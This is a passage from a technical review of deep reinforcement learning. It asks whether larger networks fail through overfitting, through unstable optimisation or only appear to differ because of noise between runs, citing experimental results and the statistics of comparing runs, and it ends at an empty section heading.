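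The pooled network had fewer parameters and overfitted less, but this doesn't show that shrinking a network generally helps. Pooling removed a large block of weights tied to particular screen positions. The pooled network in the main comparison had more channels than the other network, and *Impoola* found that widening the pooled design improved its test scores. Narrowing the convolutional layers also cuts the parameter count, but the Procgen results suggest that it makes test scores worse.

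Sokar and Castro (2025), in *Mind the GAP! The Challenges of Scale in Pixel-based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, came to a similar conclusion with Rainbow, an algorithm based on TD learning. Enlarging the whole network by a factor of four lowered its scores on Atari games. Widening only the dense layer to reach the same number of parameters lowered them almost as much. With pooling, larger networks did better than smaller ones. These Atari experiments had no separate test levels, so the drop in scores cannot count as overfitting. Pooling also helped enlarged Rainbow networks on Procgen.

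### Larger models trained on recorded data

In the experiments so far, agents gathered their own data by playing, so a larger network may have done better because it found more useful experience rather than because it learned better from the same experience. *Out-of-Distribution Generalisation with Sequence Models in Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* avoids this problem by training every model on the same logged games. In its warehouse tasks, robots must fetch shelves without colliding, and each task has its own layout and number of robots.

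In the warehouse, increasing the model from 116,000 to 6.2 million parameters steadily improved its scores on both training tasks and new ones. More recorded transitions from the same tasks raised the training score, but test scores levelled off. Adding tasks helped much more, and averaged over three algorithms, models trained on several warehouse tasks scored about 5.4 times as high on new tasks as models trained on one. In earlier single-task work with the same family of models, the best width was the smallest of those tested here. The CoinRun results were similar, as the larger network gained nothing with 100 levels and a great deal with 500.

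The study also offers a theoretical bound in which capacity has the opposite effect from the one it had in the uniform bound. Let d be the distance between a new task and the nearest training task, measured by how much their rewards and transitions differ. Suppose that no policy's return changes by more than L·d between the two tasks, and that on every training task the trained policy falls at most ε short of the best possible return. Then on the new task

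shortfall from the best return ≤ ε + 2·L·d

The proof compares the trained policy with the new task's best policy by way of the nearest training task. Moving the best policy from the new task to the training task lowers its performance by at most L·d. On the training task, the trained policy performs at most ε worse than that policy. Moving the trained policy to the new task lowers its performance by at most another L·d. On the new task, the trained policy is therefore at most 2L·d + ε worse than the best policy. More varied training tasks reduce d, and a larger model can reduce ε by fitting the training tasks better. The bound has no term that grows with the number of parameters.

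The bound depends heavily on the assumption about L, however. The paper shows that this assumption holds when rewards and transitions vary smoothly between tasks, but its argument gives a large value of L. With γ = 0.99, rewards between 0 and 1 and both smoothness constants set to 1, L is 10,000. The return cannot exceed 100, so the bound is informative only when d is below 0.005. The bound describes how varied tasks and larger models could help, but it is too loose to predict the size of the benefit.

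Two features of the experiment limit how far its results apply to ordinary reinforcement learning. The models learned from logged data and never explored, so the result might change if they had to collect their own data. The test tasks also deliberately differed from the training tasks, for example in the number of robots, so a drop in score combines the effects of overfitting and of a change in the source of the tasks. Each configuration was run with three seeds.

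### How extra layers could reduce overfitting

None of this explains why a network with more weights should overfit less. The usual proposal is implicit regularisation, meaning that the training procedure favours some solutions over others without a penalty or other explicit constraint. In *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019) studied this effect in cases where an agent relies on parts of the image that don't affect how the game works.

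Their example is the game *Sonic the Hedgehog*, with 47 training levels and 11 test levels. Trained agents responded strongly to the timer and scoreboard in the corner of the screen, which change as the agent advances through a level. An agent given only the scoreboard as input reached the same training score as the others. When the experimenters blacked out the scoreboard during training, the average test score rose from 1,052 to 1,141 for Nature-CNN and from 1,130 to 1,250 for an IMPALA network. The standard deviation between runs was about 40.

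A toy calculation shows how this kind of overfitting arises. Suppose an agent sees two numbers, a real signal and a background that varies from level to level. Its action is w₁ times the signal plus w₂ times the background. In the only training level, both numbers are 1 and the right action is 2. Any weights with w₁ + w₂ = 2 are perfect there, including the general rule (2, 0) and absurd choices such as (10, −8). Gradient descent starting from (0, 0) changes both weights equally and stops at (1, 1), the solution with the smallest sum of squares. This effect, called implicit regularisation, avoids the absurd choices but still puts half of the weight on the background. In a new level with the same signal but a background of −1, the agent therefore chooses 0 instead of 2. If the training set had included both levels, the only perfect solution would have been (2, 0).

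Song and colleagues proved that the same thing happens in a one-step version of the linear quadratic regulator, a standard control problem in which the state responds linearly to the agent's actions and the cost is quadratic. Gradient descent cannot remove the part of the policy that depends on the background, so some generalisation gap is unavoidable. They then ran experiments on the full problem, in which the agent observed 100 numbers computed from the state in the same way in every level and 1,000 computed in a way that differed between levels. Their results suggest that the gap grows roughly with the square root of the number of level-specific inputs.

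The policy in these experiments was a matrix K that turned the observation into an action. Song and colleagues enlarged it by replacing K with a product of several matrices, K₀K₁⋯K_j, which is equivalent to a network with no nonlinear steps between its layers. A product of matrices is still a single matrix, so the extra layers did not let the policy compute anything new. Adding them still reduced the generalisation gap, as did widening the middle of a two-layer version. In both cases, the combined matrix K ended up smaller by several standard measures. The extra weights changed the path of gradient descent and led it to a solution that relied less on the level-specific inputs.

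All of these networks could represent the same policies, so the uniform bound is the same for all of them, but their measured generalisation gaps differed. This is a serious problem for the simple capacity argument.

This experiment differs greatly from training a game-playing agent, because the policies were linear and Song and colleagues could calculate the gradient exactly, whereas PPO estimates it from noisy samples of play. They also report implicit regularisation in neural-network policies on some standard control tasks, which makes the idea more plausible for CoinRun. But implicit regularisation does not explain why IMPALA-CNN and Nature-CNN tied with 100 levels. Perhaps, with so few levels, gradient descent can learn to recognise each level as easily as it can learn to play, whatever the size of the network.

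## The case that larger networks fail through unstable optimisation

On the optimisation view, many large networks do badly because their updates are unstable, so they never master even the training task. A lower learning rate might help such a network, but more training levels would not.

### Large policies under PPO and other algorithms

The best-known evidence comes from Henderson and colleagues, who tested network size on two simulated bodies, the one-legged Hopper and the two-legged HalfCheetah. They enlarged the policy network without changing the other settings.

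The table gives average returns and standard errors for four algorithms, with the sizes of the policy's two hidden layers in brackets. TRPO is PPO's predecessor, and ACKTR is a related policy-gradient method. DDPG learns a Q-network from a replay buffer and trains the policy to pick actions to which the Q-network assigns high values. Henderson and colleagues ran several implementations of TRPO and DDPG, and the table shows one of each.

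| Algorithm | Body | Policy (64, 64) | Policy (400, 300) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Hopper | 2790 ± 62 | 61 ± 33 |
| PPO | HalfCheetah | 2201 ± 323 | −1180 ± 444 |
| TRPO | Hopper | 2674 ± 227 | 2980 ± 35 |
| TRPO | HalfCheetah | 1939 ± 140 | 1791 ± 224 |
| DDPG | Hopper | 1632 ± 459 | 1419 ± 313 |
| DDPG | HalfCheetah | 4198 ± 606 | 5579 ± 354 |
| ACKTR | Hopper | 1608 ± 66 | 2577 ± 529 |
| ACKTR | HalfCheetah | 2691 ± 231 | 2653 ± 408 |

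PPO's collapse is too large to be run-to-run noise. On Hopper the drop is about 39 times the standard error of the difference, and on HalfCheetah about six times. Hopper earns roughly one point for every step it stays upright, so a policy that only kept its balance for the full 1,000 steps would score about 1,000. The large policy scored 61, which means it fell over almost at once.

The gains from larger policies are much less certain. TRPO's gain on Hopper is 1.3 standard errors, and DDPG's gain on HalfCheetah is 2.0. In another implementation of DDPG, the larger policy averaged 850 on HalfCheetah, while the smaller one averaged 1573. A few entries in the original tables also repeat exactly for different networks, which may be copying errors. The results support the claim that a large policy can ruin PPO at these settings, but they are weak evidence that a large policy helps the other algorithms.

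Enlarging the value network instead of the policy gave different results. PPO barely changed on Hopper, at 2704 ± 37, but fell to 1523 ± 297 on HalfCheetah. ACKTR, which had coped well with a large policy, fell from 1930 ± 185 to 152 ± 47 on Hopper and from 3018 ± 386 to 518 ± 632 on HalfCheetah. The damage depended on which network grew and on how the algorithm updated it, which suggests that extra capacity is not harmful in itself.

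### How far each update moved the policy

Henderson and colleagues report in a footnote that the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of a PPO update was on average 33.52 times as high with the large network as with the small one. KL divergence measures how much the new policy's action probabilities differ from the old policy's, so this result helps to explain PPO's collapse.

The policies in these tasks are Gaussian. For each joint, the network outputs a mean action μ, and the agent draws its actual action from a bell curve around that mean with standard deviation σ. If an update moves the mean and leaves σ alone, then

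KL = (μ_new − μ_old)² / 2σ²

KL therefore grows with the square of the shift, so a 33.52-fold rise in KL corresponds to a shift √33.52 ≈ 5.8 times as large. If an update moved the small network's mean by 0.1σ, giving a KL of 0.005, the corresponding update would move the large network's mean by 0.58σ, giving a KL of 0.168. This conversion is approximate because these policies also learn σ, and a narrower bell curve gives a higher KL for the same shift.

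A 0.58σ shift in the mean exceeds PPO's intended limits, which are meant to keep an action's new probability between 0.8 and 1.2 times its old one. If an action one standard deviation above the old mean turned out well, moving the mean towards it by 0.1σ multiplies its probability by 1.10, which is within the limits. Moving the mean by 0.58σ multiplies it by 1.51, and multiplies the probability of an action one standard deviation below the old mean by 0.47.

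Clipping does not prevent this, since it doesn't pull the policy back once a step has overshot. In these experiments PPO made ten passes over each batch of 2,048 environment steps in minibatches of 64, so it took 320 gradient steps before gathering new data. TRPO directly limits the average KL divergence of each update, to 0.01 at Henderson and colleagues' settings. For a single joint with fixed σ, that allows the mean action to shift by about 0.14σ, however many units the network has. This may be why TRPO still worked with a policy network on which PPO failed.

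### Why a wider network can need a lower learning rate

A simple calculation shows how extra width can turn a safe learning rate into a dangerous one. Suppose that a network's output y is the sum of n hidden units h₁ to hₙ, each multiplied by its own weight. Gradient descent with learning rate η tries to reduce the squared error (y − t)²/2 for some target t. One step changes the weight on unit hᵢ by η·(t − y)·hᵢ, so the output changes by

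η·(h₁² + … + hₙ²)·(t − y)

If the units take similar values in a narrow and a wide network, the sum in the first bracket grows in proportion to n. If η makes the factor in front of (t − y) equal to 0.5 for a layer of 64 units, each step halves the error. With 300 units, the width of the large policy's last hidden layer, the same η gives a factor of about 2.3. Each weight still moves in the right direction, but so many move at once that the output overshoots the target. The new error is 1.3 times as large as the old one, in the opposite direction, and it grows with further steps.

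The calculation doesn't give the exact amount by which to lower the learning rate, because in real training the earlier layers change too and most optimisers rescale the gradients. Henderson and colleagues changed one setting at a time, so the large policy trained with the learning rate and clipping range of the small one. They suggest that a large network under PPO may need different values of both, but they did not report a run that tested this, so the explanation is plausible but unproven. The Procgen experiment did use lower learning rates for wider networks, and its wider PPO networks did better.

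*Reproducibility of Benchmarked Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks for Continuous Control* (Islam, Gomrokchi and colleagues, 2017) compared the same network sizes under TRPO and DDPG on the same two bodies, with five runs each. On HalfCheetah, the policy with layers of 400 and 300 units clearly outperformed the smaller ones under both algorithms. On Hopper, the large policy's advantage under TRPO was not statistically significant, and DDPG was unstable at every size.

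Henderson and colleagues later found no such advantage on HalfCheetah with an implementation of TRPO from the same code library (834 ± 317 for the small policy and 738 ± 240 for the large one). The reason is unclear. The two studies used different activation functions (the nonlinear steps between a network's layers) and different lengths of training, and either could matter. The same architecture can rank first or last on HalfCheetah, depending on the algorithm and its settings.

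### Value targets that move with the network

Bootstrapping, the use of the network's own estimates in its targets, is another source of instability in TD learning. Suppose, for example, that a value estimate with a single weight w gives state A the value w and state B the value 2w. The agent always moves from A to B, the reward is zero, and γ is 0.99. The correct value of both states is zero.

If the learner trains only on the move from A to B, the target for A is 0.99 × 2w = 1.98w, which is higher than the current estimate w if w is positive. Raising w towards the target also raises the estimate for B, and therefore the target. If each step closes a tenth of the gap, w grows by 9.8% per step and passes 100 times its starting value after 50 steps. With a target network, w rises to 1.98 times its old value while the copy stays fixed, then grows by the same factor after each reset of the copy.

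The instability here comes from having too few weights. If B had its own weight, raising the estimate for A would not change the target, and learning would stabilise. Larger networks are therefore not necessarily less stable in value learning. Sokar and Castro's Atari results also suggest this, since extra size was a disadvantage without pooling but became an advantage with it.

### Overfitting to early experience

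A replay buffer starts almost empty, so a learner that makes many updates per step trains heavily on its first few transitions. In *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) argue that agents have a "primacy bias", overfitting to these early transitions and then failing to learn from later ones.

In an extreme test of overtraining on early data, two agents learned to make a simulated four-legged body run using Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), an off-policy algorithm with an actor and critics. One agent trained normally, with one update per step. The other collected 100 transitions, made 100,000 updates on them, and then began normal training. After almost a million new transitions, the second agent had still not recovered.

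In a second experiment, Nikishin and colleagues trained SAC on the same task with nine updates per step from the start, and it performed poorly. They then gave the failed agent's replay buffer to a new agent with the same architecture and fresh random weights. The new agent improved rapidly and approached the best possible performance. The failed agent had therefore collected good enough data but could no longer learn from it.

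Their remedy is to reset the network periodically while keeping the replay buffer. For SAC, they gave all the networks new random weights every 200,000 steps. The scores below cover ten control tasks with ten runs each and are interquartile means, which average the middle half of the results.

| Updates per step | Without resets | With resets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 401 |
| 9 | 459 | 628 |
| 32 | 301 | 651 |
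| 128 | 149 | 584 |
| 256 | 39 | 520 |

At one update per step, resets may do slight harm, although the confidence intervals overlap. At 32 or more updates per step, agents with resets perform far better. The networks have a million weights with or without resets, so lack of capacity cannot explain the failures without them. A network that has been through too many early updates behaves differently from a freshly initialised one of the same size.

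These experiments varied the number of updates rather than the size of the network, so they don't show whether the primacy bias is stronger or weaker in larger networks.

### Is this just overfitting to a limited sample?

A defender of the memorisation view could cite the primacy bias as evidence. An agent that makes 100,000 updates on only 100 transitions and then fails elsewhere seems a clear case of overfitting, and Nikishin and colleagues describe the problem as a form of overfitting.

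The reply is partly right, since repeated training on a small sample did start the trouble. But overfitting to a small sample should fade as the sample grows, and in the priming experiment the agent then collected almost a million transitions without recovering. L2 regularisation reduced overfitting to the training levels in CoinRun, but Nikishin and colleagues tried eleven strengths of it on the heavily primed agent and none made a difference.

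A more direct test for overfitting is to check whether the critic fits the early data, because an overfitted critic should be accurate on the transitions it trained on and inaccurate elsewhere. In *Dissecting Deep RL with High Update Ratios*, Hussing, Voelcker and colleagues (2024) repeated the priming experiment on a simpler task, spinning an object with a simulated finger. They collected 1,000 random transitions and made 25,000, 50,000 or 100,000 updates on them, with five seeds.

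The critic's estimates started at a reasonable level and then became enormous, even for the states and actions in its own training data. Rewards in these tasks lie between 0 and 1 and γ is 0.99, so no true value can exceed 100. The agents could still learn after priming, but longer priming delayed the start of learning because they first had to unlearn the inflated values. A critic this wrong about its own training data has failed to fit that data, which is nearly the opposite of memorising it.

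Hussing and colleagues attribute the failure to actions that are missing from the replay buffer. Each target depends on the critic's value estimate for the action that the current policy would take in the next state. If the agent has never tried that action there, the data cannot correct an overestimate. The policy then shifts towards the overrated action, and the inflated value feeds back into the targets. They suspect that the optimiser's momentum makes this worse by carrying the effect of earlier gradients into later steps.

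Without adding any data, they tested part of this account by using a penalty during priming to keep the policy close to the actions in the buffer. The values still diverged, but much less. In another test, also without added data, they rescaled the critic's last hidden layer to a fixed length. This stopped the divergence, and the primed agents began to learn immediately.

Values also diverged without artificial priming when Hussing and colleagues trained SAC on a simulated humanoid with 32 updates per step. This happened at different times in different runs, and not only at the beginning, which is hard to explain as overfitting to early experience. They suggest that the cause is poor coverage of the possible states and actions rather than the amount of experience.

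This evidence does not rule out overfitting in every case. Hussing and colleagues used a different body and ten times as many transitions for priming, so they have not shown that the four-legged agent failed for the same reason. They question the overfitting explanation only "in parts". A critic can also overfit without diverging, and Li and colleagues' evidence on held-out TD error may reflect such milder cases. But these caveats give little support to the claim that large networks memorise, because at least some of the failures attributed to early overfitting are failures to fit the training data, and neither set of priming experiments compared a large network with a small one.

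### Loss of feature rank

A network can also lose part of its effective capacity while keeping the same number of weights. The last hidden layer of a Q-network turns each state and action into a list of numbers, called features, and the output layer combines these features into a value. If the features of different states become too similar, the network cannot give those states very different values.

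Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2020), in *Implicit Under-Parameterization Inhibits Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured this with the effective rank. They put the features of many states and actions into a matrix and computed its singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ σ_d, where d is the number of features. Each singular value measures how strongly the features vary in one independent direction. The effective rank is the smallest k for which

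(σ₁ + … + σ_k) / (σ₁ + … + σ_d) ≥ 0.99

With four features and singular values of 10, 5, 0.1 and 0.05, the first two make up 99.01% of the total, so the effective rank is 2.

In Q-networks trained on recorded Atari games, the effective rank of the learned features rose at first and then dropped, often to between 20 and 100 out of a possible 512. Performance usually fell with it. When agents gathered their own data, taking more gradient steps per transition made the rank drop earlier. The rank still collapsed with a recorded dataset four times as large, so a shortage of data was not the root cause.

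Kumar and colleagues identified bootstrapping as the cause by removing it. When they trained a network on the returns that had actually followed each action, instead of on targets computed from its own estimates, the rank did not collapse. It still collapsed when they kept the bootstrapped targets but reinitialised the network's weights before each new round. In their theoretical explanation, gradient descent favours low-rank features, a form of implicit regularisation that often helps when the targets are fixed. With bootstrapping, the simplified network produces the next set of targets, so the simplification can build up from round to round.

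It is less clear how much of the poor performance comes from the loss of rank itself. Kumar and colleagues accept that their penalty, which keeps the singular values closer together, treats a symptom. With recorded data, the penalty improved the standard DQN algorithm on all 16 Atari games tested, by a median of 74.5%. When agents gathered their own data, it raised Rainbow's median performance by 20.6% but lowered DQN's by 11.5%.

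Late in training, a wide Q-network may behave like a much narrower one, and so may represent less than its number of weights would suggest. The main experiments did not compare widths, so they do not show whether wide networks lose a larger share of their rank than narrow ones.

### Plasticity loss

As an agent improves, its value network has to fit a series of changing targets. Plasticity loss is a decline in the network's ability to do so. Lyle, Rowland and Dabney (2022) call it capacity loss in *Understanding and Preventing Capacity Loss in Reinforcement Learning*. To measure it, they took networks saved at different stages of Atari training and trained each for another 50,000 steps on new, arbitrary targets generated by a randomly initialised network. They then recorded the remaining error. For three algorithms based on Q-learning, networks from later in training had modestly higher error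 on average in most games.

They also tested networks of different sizes in a simpler setting without reinforcement learning. Each network had to fit 30 sets of random targets in turn for the same 1,000 images of handwritten digits, with a fixed number of training steps per set. The error rose from one set to the next, most of all in the smaller networks, but it fell in networks with about a million parameters. In those networks, practice on earlier targets made later ones easier to fit.

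On this measure, larger networks are affected less, which goes against the simple version of the optimisation view, that size itself makes training unstable. However, the result comes from a supervised task with arbitrary targets, and a million parameters for 1,000 images is a generous ratio. Lyle and colleagues leave open whether the networks commonly used on Atari are large enough, relative to the difficulty of their task, to be protected in the same way.

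Games with rare rewards produced more severe failures. Lyle and colleagues tracked another version of feature rank, which counts the singular values above a fixed threshold. This count falls if all the features shrink towards zero together, whereas Kumar and colleagues' effective rank stays the same because it depends only on the singular values' relative sizes. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, where an agent must do a lot before it earns any points, some agents' features collapsed almost completely. In a version of Pong with fewer rewards, one run made no progress until its features had recovered from such a collapse. Agents with a very low feature rank rarely made progress, though a high rank did not guarantee a good score.

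To prevent the collapse, Lyle and colleagues added extra outputs to the network and a penalty that grew as those outputs moved away from multiples of their initial values. This improved Rainbow's performance considerably in *Montezuma's Revenge* but slowed learning in some other games. They suspected that in those games the penalty left the network too little capacity to fit its real targets. When they doubled the width of the last hidden layer, the disadvantage shrank or disappeared, and in some games the network with the penalty outperformed the one without it.

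## The case that much of the difference is noise between runs

On the noise view, many of the reported score differences between large and small networks don't need an explanation like the three above, because two groups of runs can differ just as much when only their seeds differ.

### Ten identical runs

Henderson and colleagues trained TRPO ten times on HalfCheetah, changing only the seed. They split the runs into two groups of five and averaged the learning curves within each group. The two average curves clearly differed. A t-test gave t = −9.09, which is the difference between the two averages divided by its standard error. The p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if both groups came from the same distribution, was 0.0016.

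Both groups came from the same distribution, so the low p-value is a false positive. One possible cause is the correlation between points on a learning curve. A run that is ahead after a million steps is usually still ahead a little later, so a test that counted every point as a new observation would greatly exaggerate the evidence. Henderson and colleagues probably did not do this. They describe the result as an average test over the whole of training, and a single comparison of five runs with five at t = −9.09 would give a p-value of about 0.00002 rather than the published value. The published figures therefore look like averages of many tests, one at each point of the curve. Each of those tests could be valid, but because the points are correlated, a hundred of them add little to the evidence from one.

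The way Henderson and colleagues split the runs may matter more. Ten runs can form two groups of five in 126 ways, and they do not explain in their main text how they chose one. Putting the five best runs in one group and the five worst in the other would typically give a t of about 4 and a p-value of about 0.003, even if the scores were normally distributed. A test that compared the chosen split with the other 125 could never give a p-value below 1/126, or about 0.008. The experiment shows that identical settings can produce very different averages, but not how often this happens.

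Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, measured how often statistical tests find a difference between two groups of runs of the same algorithm. They reduced each run to its average return over the last 100 evaluation episodes, which removes the problem of correlated points within a run. From 42 runs of DDPG on HalfCheetah, they repeatedly drew two random groups and tested for a difference at the 5% level. With five runs per group, a t-test that allows for unequal variances gave a false positive slightly more than 5% of the time. A bootstrap test, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the observed runs, did so about 10% of the time.

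A sound test comparing runs with identical settings reports a false difference perhaps once in ten or twenty attempts. Even that error rate is a problem when a study makes many comparisons. Henderson and colleagues' two tables of network sizes compare the largest network with the smallest 30 times, so one or two of those differences should pass a 5% test by chance.

### How many runs a comparison needs

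A test can also miss a real difference, and its power is the probability that it will detect one. Let δ be the true difference between two networks' average scores and σ the standard deviation between runs of the same network. For 80% power at the 5% level, the number of runs per network is roughly

n ≈ 2·(1.96 + 0.84)²·(σ/δ)² ≈ 15.7·(σ/δ)²

where 1.96 comes from the 5% level and 0.84 from the 80% power. If the difference equals one standard deviation, each network needs about 16 runs. If it is half that, each needs about 63. (A t-test needs about one more run in each case, because it has to estimate σ from the data.)

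Studies of network size usually have three to five runs per network. With five, a t-test detects a true difference of one standard deviation only about 29% of the time. To be detected 80% of the time, the true difference must be about two standard deviations with five runs per network, or about three standard deviations with three runs. Small studies also overestimate the effects they detect. With five runs, the observed difference must be at least about 1.5 standard deviations to be significant, so a true difference of one standard deviation will look too large whenever the test detects it.

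Colas and colleagues compared two ways of making DDPG explore. With five seeds each, the averages were 3523 and 4905, and the t-test was not significant. They calculated a 51% chance of missing a true difference of that size, which ten seeds each would cut to 19%. They then ran ten seeds each and got a p-value of 0.0037. They warn that a few pilot runs tend to underestimate the standard deviation between runs. In one of their simulations, a bad but realistic underestimate from five runs led to a plan for seven runs when the comparison needed 17.

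By the same formula, detecting DDPG's apparent gain from a larger policy on HalfCheetah, about 1.2 standard deviations, would require about 11 runs per network rather than five.

It is even harder to show that large networks are less consistent than small ones. With five runs of each, one standard deviation must be about three times the other for the difference to be significant at the 5% level. Most of Henderson and colleagues' comparisons don't reach that ratio. TRPO on Hopper exceeds it, but there the larger network had the smaller standard deviation.

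### Where the spread comes from

A run involves many random choices. *Deterministic Implementations for Reproducibility in Deep Reinforcement Learning* tested their effects separately. The experimenters first trained DQN on the Atari game Breakout with every source of randomness controlled, and five such runs gave identical results. They then let one source vary at a time, again with five runs, and measured the scores after 20 million steps.

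| What varied between runs | Average score | Standard deviation, as a share of the average |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 146.7 | 0% |
| Batches drawn from the replay buffer | 132.8 | 7% |
| Arithmetic on the graphics processor | 126.5 | 12% |
| Exploratory actions | 126.9 | 17% |
| Sticky actions in the game | 29.0 | 38% |
| Initial weights | 108.6 | 44% |

The hardware result is the most surprising, since those five runs had the same seeds. Fixing the seed does not always make a run repeatable, because a graphics processor may add the same numbers in a different order each time, and rounding then changes the last digits. Eventually the difference is large enough for the agents in two runs to choose different actions. From then on they collect different data, which pushes their networks further apart.

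The ranking in the table is uncertain because each standard deviation comes from only five runs. The experimenters could not show that initial weights cause more spread than exploratory actions.

In *Is High Variance Unavoidable in RL?*, Bjorck, Gomes and Weinberger (2021) trained pairs of agents on simulated control tasks, giving both members of a pair the same initial weights and the same early experience. The scores within a pair were almost uncorrelated, so there was no sign that some initial weights were luckier than others. This result is compatible with the finding above about initial weights, though the two seem to conflict and come from different algorithms and tasks. If small differences grow during training, changing the initial weights is enough to scatter the results, and runs that start from the same weights can scatter too.

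A trained agent's score also varies from one episode to the next. Clary, Foley and colleagues (2019), in *Let's Play Again*, trained three algorithms on five Atari games with ten seeds each, then had every trained agent play 100 games. On Breakout, one algorithm's average was 209.3 with a standard error of only 3.2, yet its individual scores covered nearly the whole range possible on the first level. On Q\*bert, another algorithm's scores formed two clusters, with few games scoring near the average of 2425, which fell between them. Playing more episodes takes little compute and gives a more accurate estimate of one agent's performance, but it doesn't show how another training run would turn out.

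Picking the best run makes all of this worse. Among ten equally good runs whose scores follow a bell curve, the best will typically be about 1.5 standard deviations above the average by luck. Clary and colleagues point out that this favours methods with erratic results over those that perform well.

### Failed runs that better training can prevent

Bjorck and colleagues argue that much of the spread between runs comes from runs that fail early and never recover, so it may not be a fixed property of reinforcement learning. They studied an actor-critic agent that learns from images, using 40 seeds on each of five control tasks chosen for their high variance. On a task with a two-legged walker, the average score was 769 and the standard deviation was 350. Most runs did well, but several learned almost nothing.

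Bjorck and colleagues tested several explanations for the variation between runs. Replacing some of a trained agent's actions with random ones lowered its score only gradually, so the task did not require unusual precision. Poor early image processing was not the main cause either, because starting with already trained image layers barely changed the average standard deviation, which was 174 compared with 181.

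The failed runs had saturated actions. The actor passes its raw output through the tanh function, which maps it to between −1 and 1. The slope of tanh is 1 at a raw output of 0 but about 0.0002 at 5, so an actor with very large raw outputs takes extreme actions and receives almost no gradient to correct them. Rescaling the features in the actor's last hidden layer to a fixed length raised the walker's average to 957 and cut its standard deviation to 8 over ten seeds.

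A combination of fixes reduced the average standard deviation across 21 tasks by a factor of more than three and raised the average score. By the power formula, dividing σ by three divides the number of runs needed by nine. However, an earlier version of the combination did worse than the original agent on two tasks. Bjorck and colleagues also tested only one type of agent, so other algorithms may need different fixes.

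The noise view and the optimisation view are hard to tell apart when there are few runs. Suppose a small network fails in 10% of runs and a large one in 30%. That is a real effect of size on optimisation, but detecting it reliably would take about 60 runs per network, and with five runs each it would look like noise.

### Reporting results from a few runs

Few laboratories can do 60 runs, so part of the remedy is to report how uncertain the results are. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, examined a benchmark of 26 Atari games on which researchers usually reported the median score across games from three to ten runs. They trained 100 runs of each of five algorithms and drew smaller samples from them. Estimating the median reliably took 50 to 100 runs. Detecting a 25% improvement took 25 runs, and detecting a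 10% improvement took 100.

Agarwal and colleagues recommend the interquartile mean of all scores, pooled over runs and games, which needs far fewer runs than the median. They report it with an interval from a stratified bootstrap. For each game, they draw as many runs as the experiment had, allowing repeats. They then calculate the interquartile mean of all the drawn scores, repeat the process thousands of times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. The intervals were reliable with about ten runs per game but too narrow with three.

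Agarwal and colleagues give this advice for runs pooled from many tasks. Colas and colleagues, who say never to use a bootstrap test with fewer than 20 runs, were comparing algorithms on a single task, which may explain the apparent conflict. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) recommends the bootstrap as the default for most comparisons, with t-based intervals where the distribution of scores allows them.

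The interquartile mean can hide instability. If fewer than a quarter of the scores come from failed runs, it can drop all of them, and those failures may be what distinguishes a large network from a small one. Agarwal and colleagues also recommend performance profiles, which would reveal the failures because they show the share of runs that score above each possible threshold.

Statistical reanalysis of published results has cast doubt on many claims of progress. On Procgen, several algorithms reported to improve on an earlier one had only a 50 to 70% chance of beating it on a randomly chosen game. Textbooks now caution against relying on a single run, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* calls a result from one seed "an anecdote".

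### The same problem in reasoning models

Many tests of language models are short, which adds another source of noise. AIME 2024, a popular mathematics test, has 30 problems. If a model answers each problem once and gets half of them right, the standard error of its score is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 30), or about 9 percentage points.

That figure includes the luck of which problems are on the test. If the same model retakes the same test, its score varies less, because it solves some problems almost every time and others almost never. On a 30-problem test where a model always solves ten problems, never solves another ten and solves each of the rest half the time, the standard deviation between attempts would be 5.3 points. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, measured 6.3 points for a 7-billion-parameter model that averaged 52.3% over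 ten attempts. They also report standard deviations of 5 to 15 points across nine models and three tests. The upper figure is probably a range between attempts, since independent answers to 30 problems cannot give a true standard deviation above 9.1 points. The review *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026) describes 15 points as how far apart two attempts can be.

Hardware also affected AIME scores, which differed by up to 8 points when Hochlehnert and colleagues ran the same models on five computer clusters. They then retested models that other groups had trained with reinforcement learning. Most of those that started from a 1.5-billion-parameter model already trained on reasoning examples showed no significant gain over it. Reinforcement learning did produce significant gains when it started from base models without such training.

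Averaging over several answers to each problem divides the standard deviation of this noise by the square root of the number of answers, so it should fall from about 6 points with one answer to about 2 with eight and 1 with 32. Later measurements on other models agree well. *Does Scaling Reinforcement Learning Really Require More Training?* (2026) reports 6 to 8 points between rounds of single answers, *Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025) reports 2.0 points with eight answers, and *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026) reports 0.7 to 1.2 with 32.

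Testing one trained model repeatedly does not show how much results vary between training runs. *TGRL* (2026) presents its gains as reproducible after five evaluations with different seeds, but those evaluations retested trained models without repeating the training. *Not All Preferences Deserve Gradients* (2026) describes a single training run per configuration as common practice.

*When Correct Solutions Repeat* (2026) shows that a single run can be misleading. It compares GRPO, a policy-gradient method that judges each answer against other answers to the same problem, with a new variant. In the main experiment, the variant solved 8.6% of AIME problems with one answer, and GRPO solved 7.6%. GRPO was ahead with two other training seeds, so this difference looks like noise. The variant's advantage in pass@256, the probability that at least one of 256 answers is correct, seems more robust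 because it held for all three seeds, at 2.3 to 4.4 points.

Estimates of the spread between training runs vary widely. *What Broke & Why* (2026) calculates that detecting a gain of 5 points takes 16 seeds per method, a gain of 3 takes 44 and a gain of 2 takes 99. These figures match the power formula with a standard deviation of 5 points. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) found training variance about twice as large as the sampling variance that researchers usually report. But *WinDOM* (2026), which trained a small model to locate items on a computer screen, found differences of only 0.4 to 0.9 points between three GRPO runs from the same starting model. Researchers therefore have to measure the spread for their own task and training method.

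Some effects are much larger than the spread between runs. *QLPO* (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model with three seeds and found that accuracy barely changed, from 43.0% to 43.4%, but the model's answers became 49% shorter. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) reports a gain of about 18 points from its full training procedure, while three nearly identical reinforcement-learning runs differed by at most about 2 points.

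### Effects of network size that noise cannot explain

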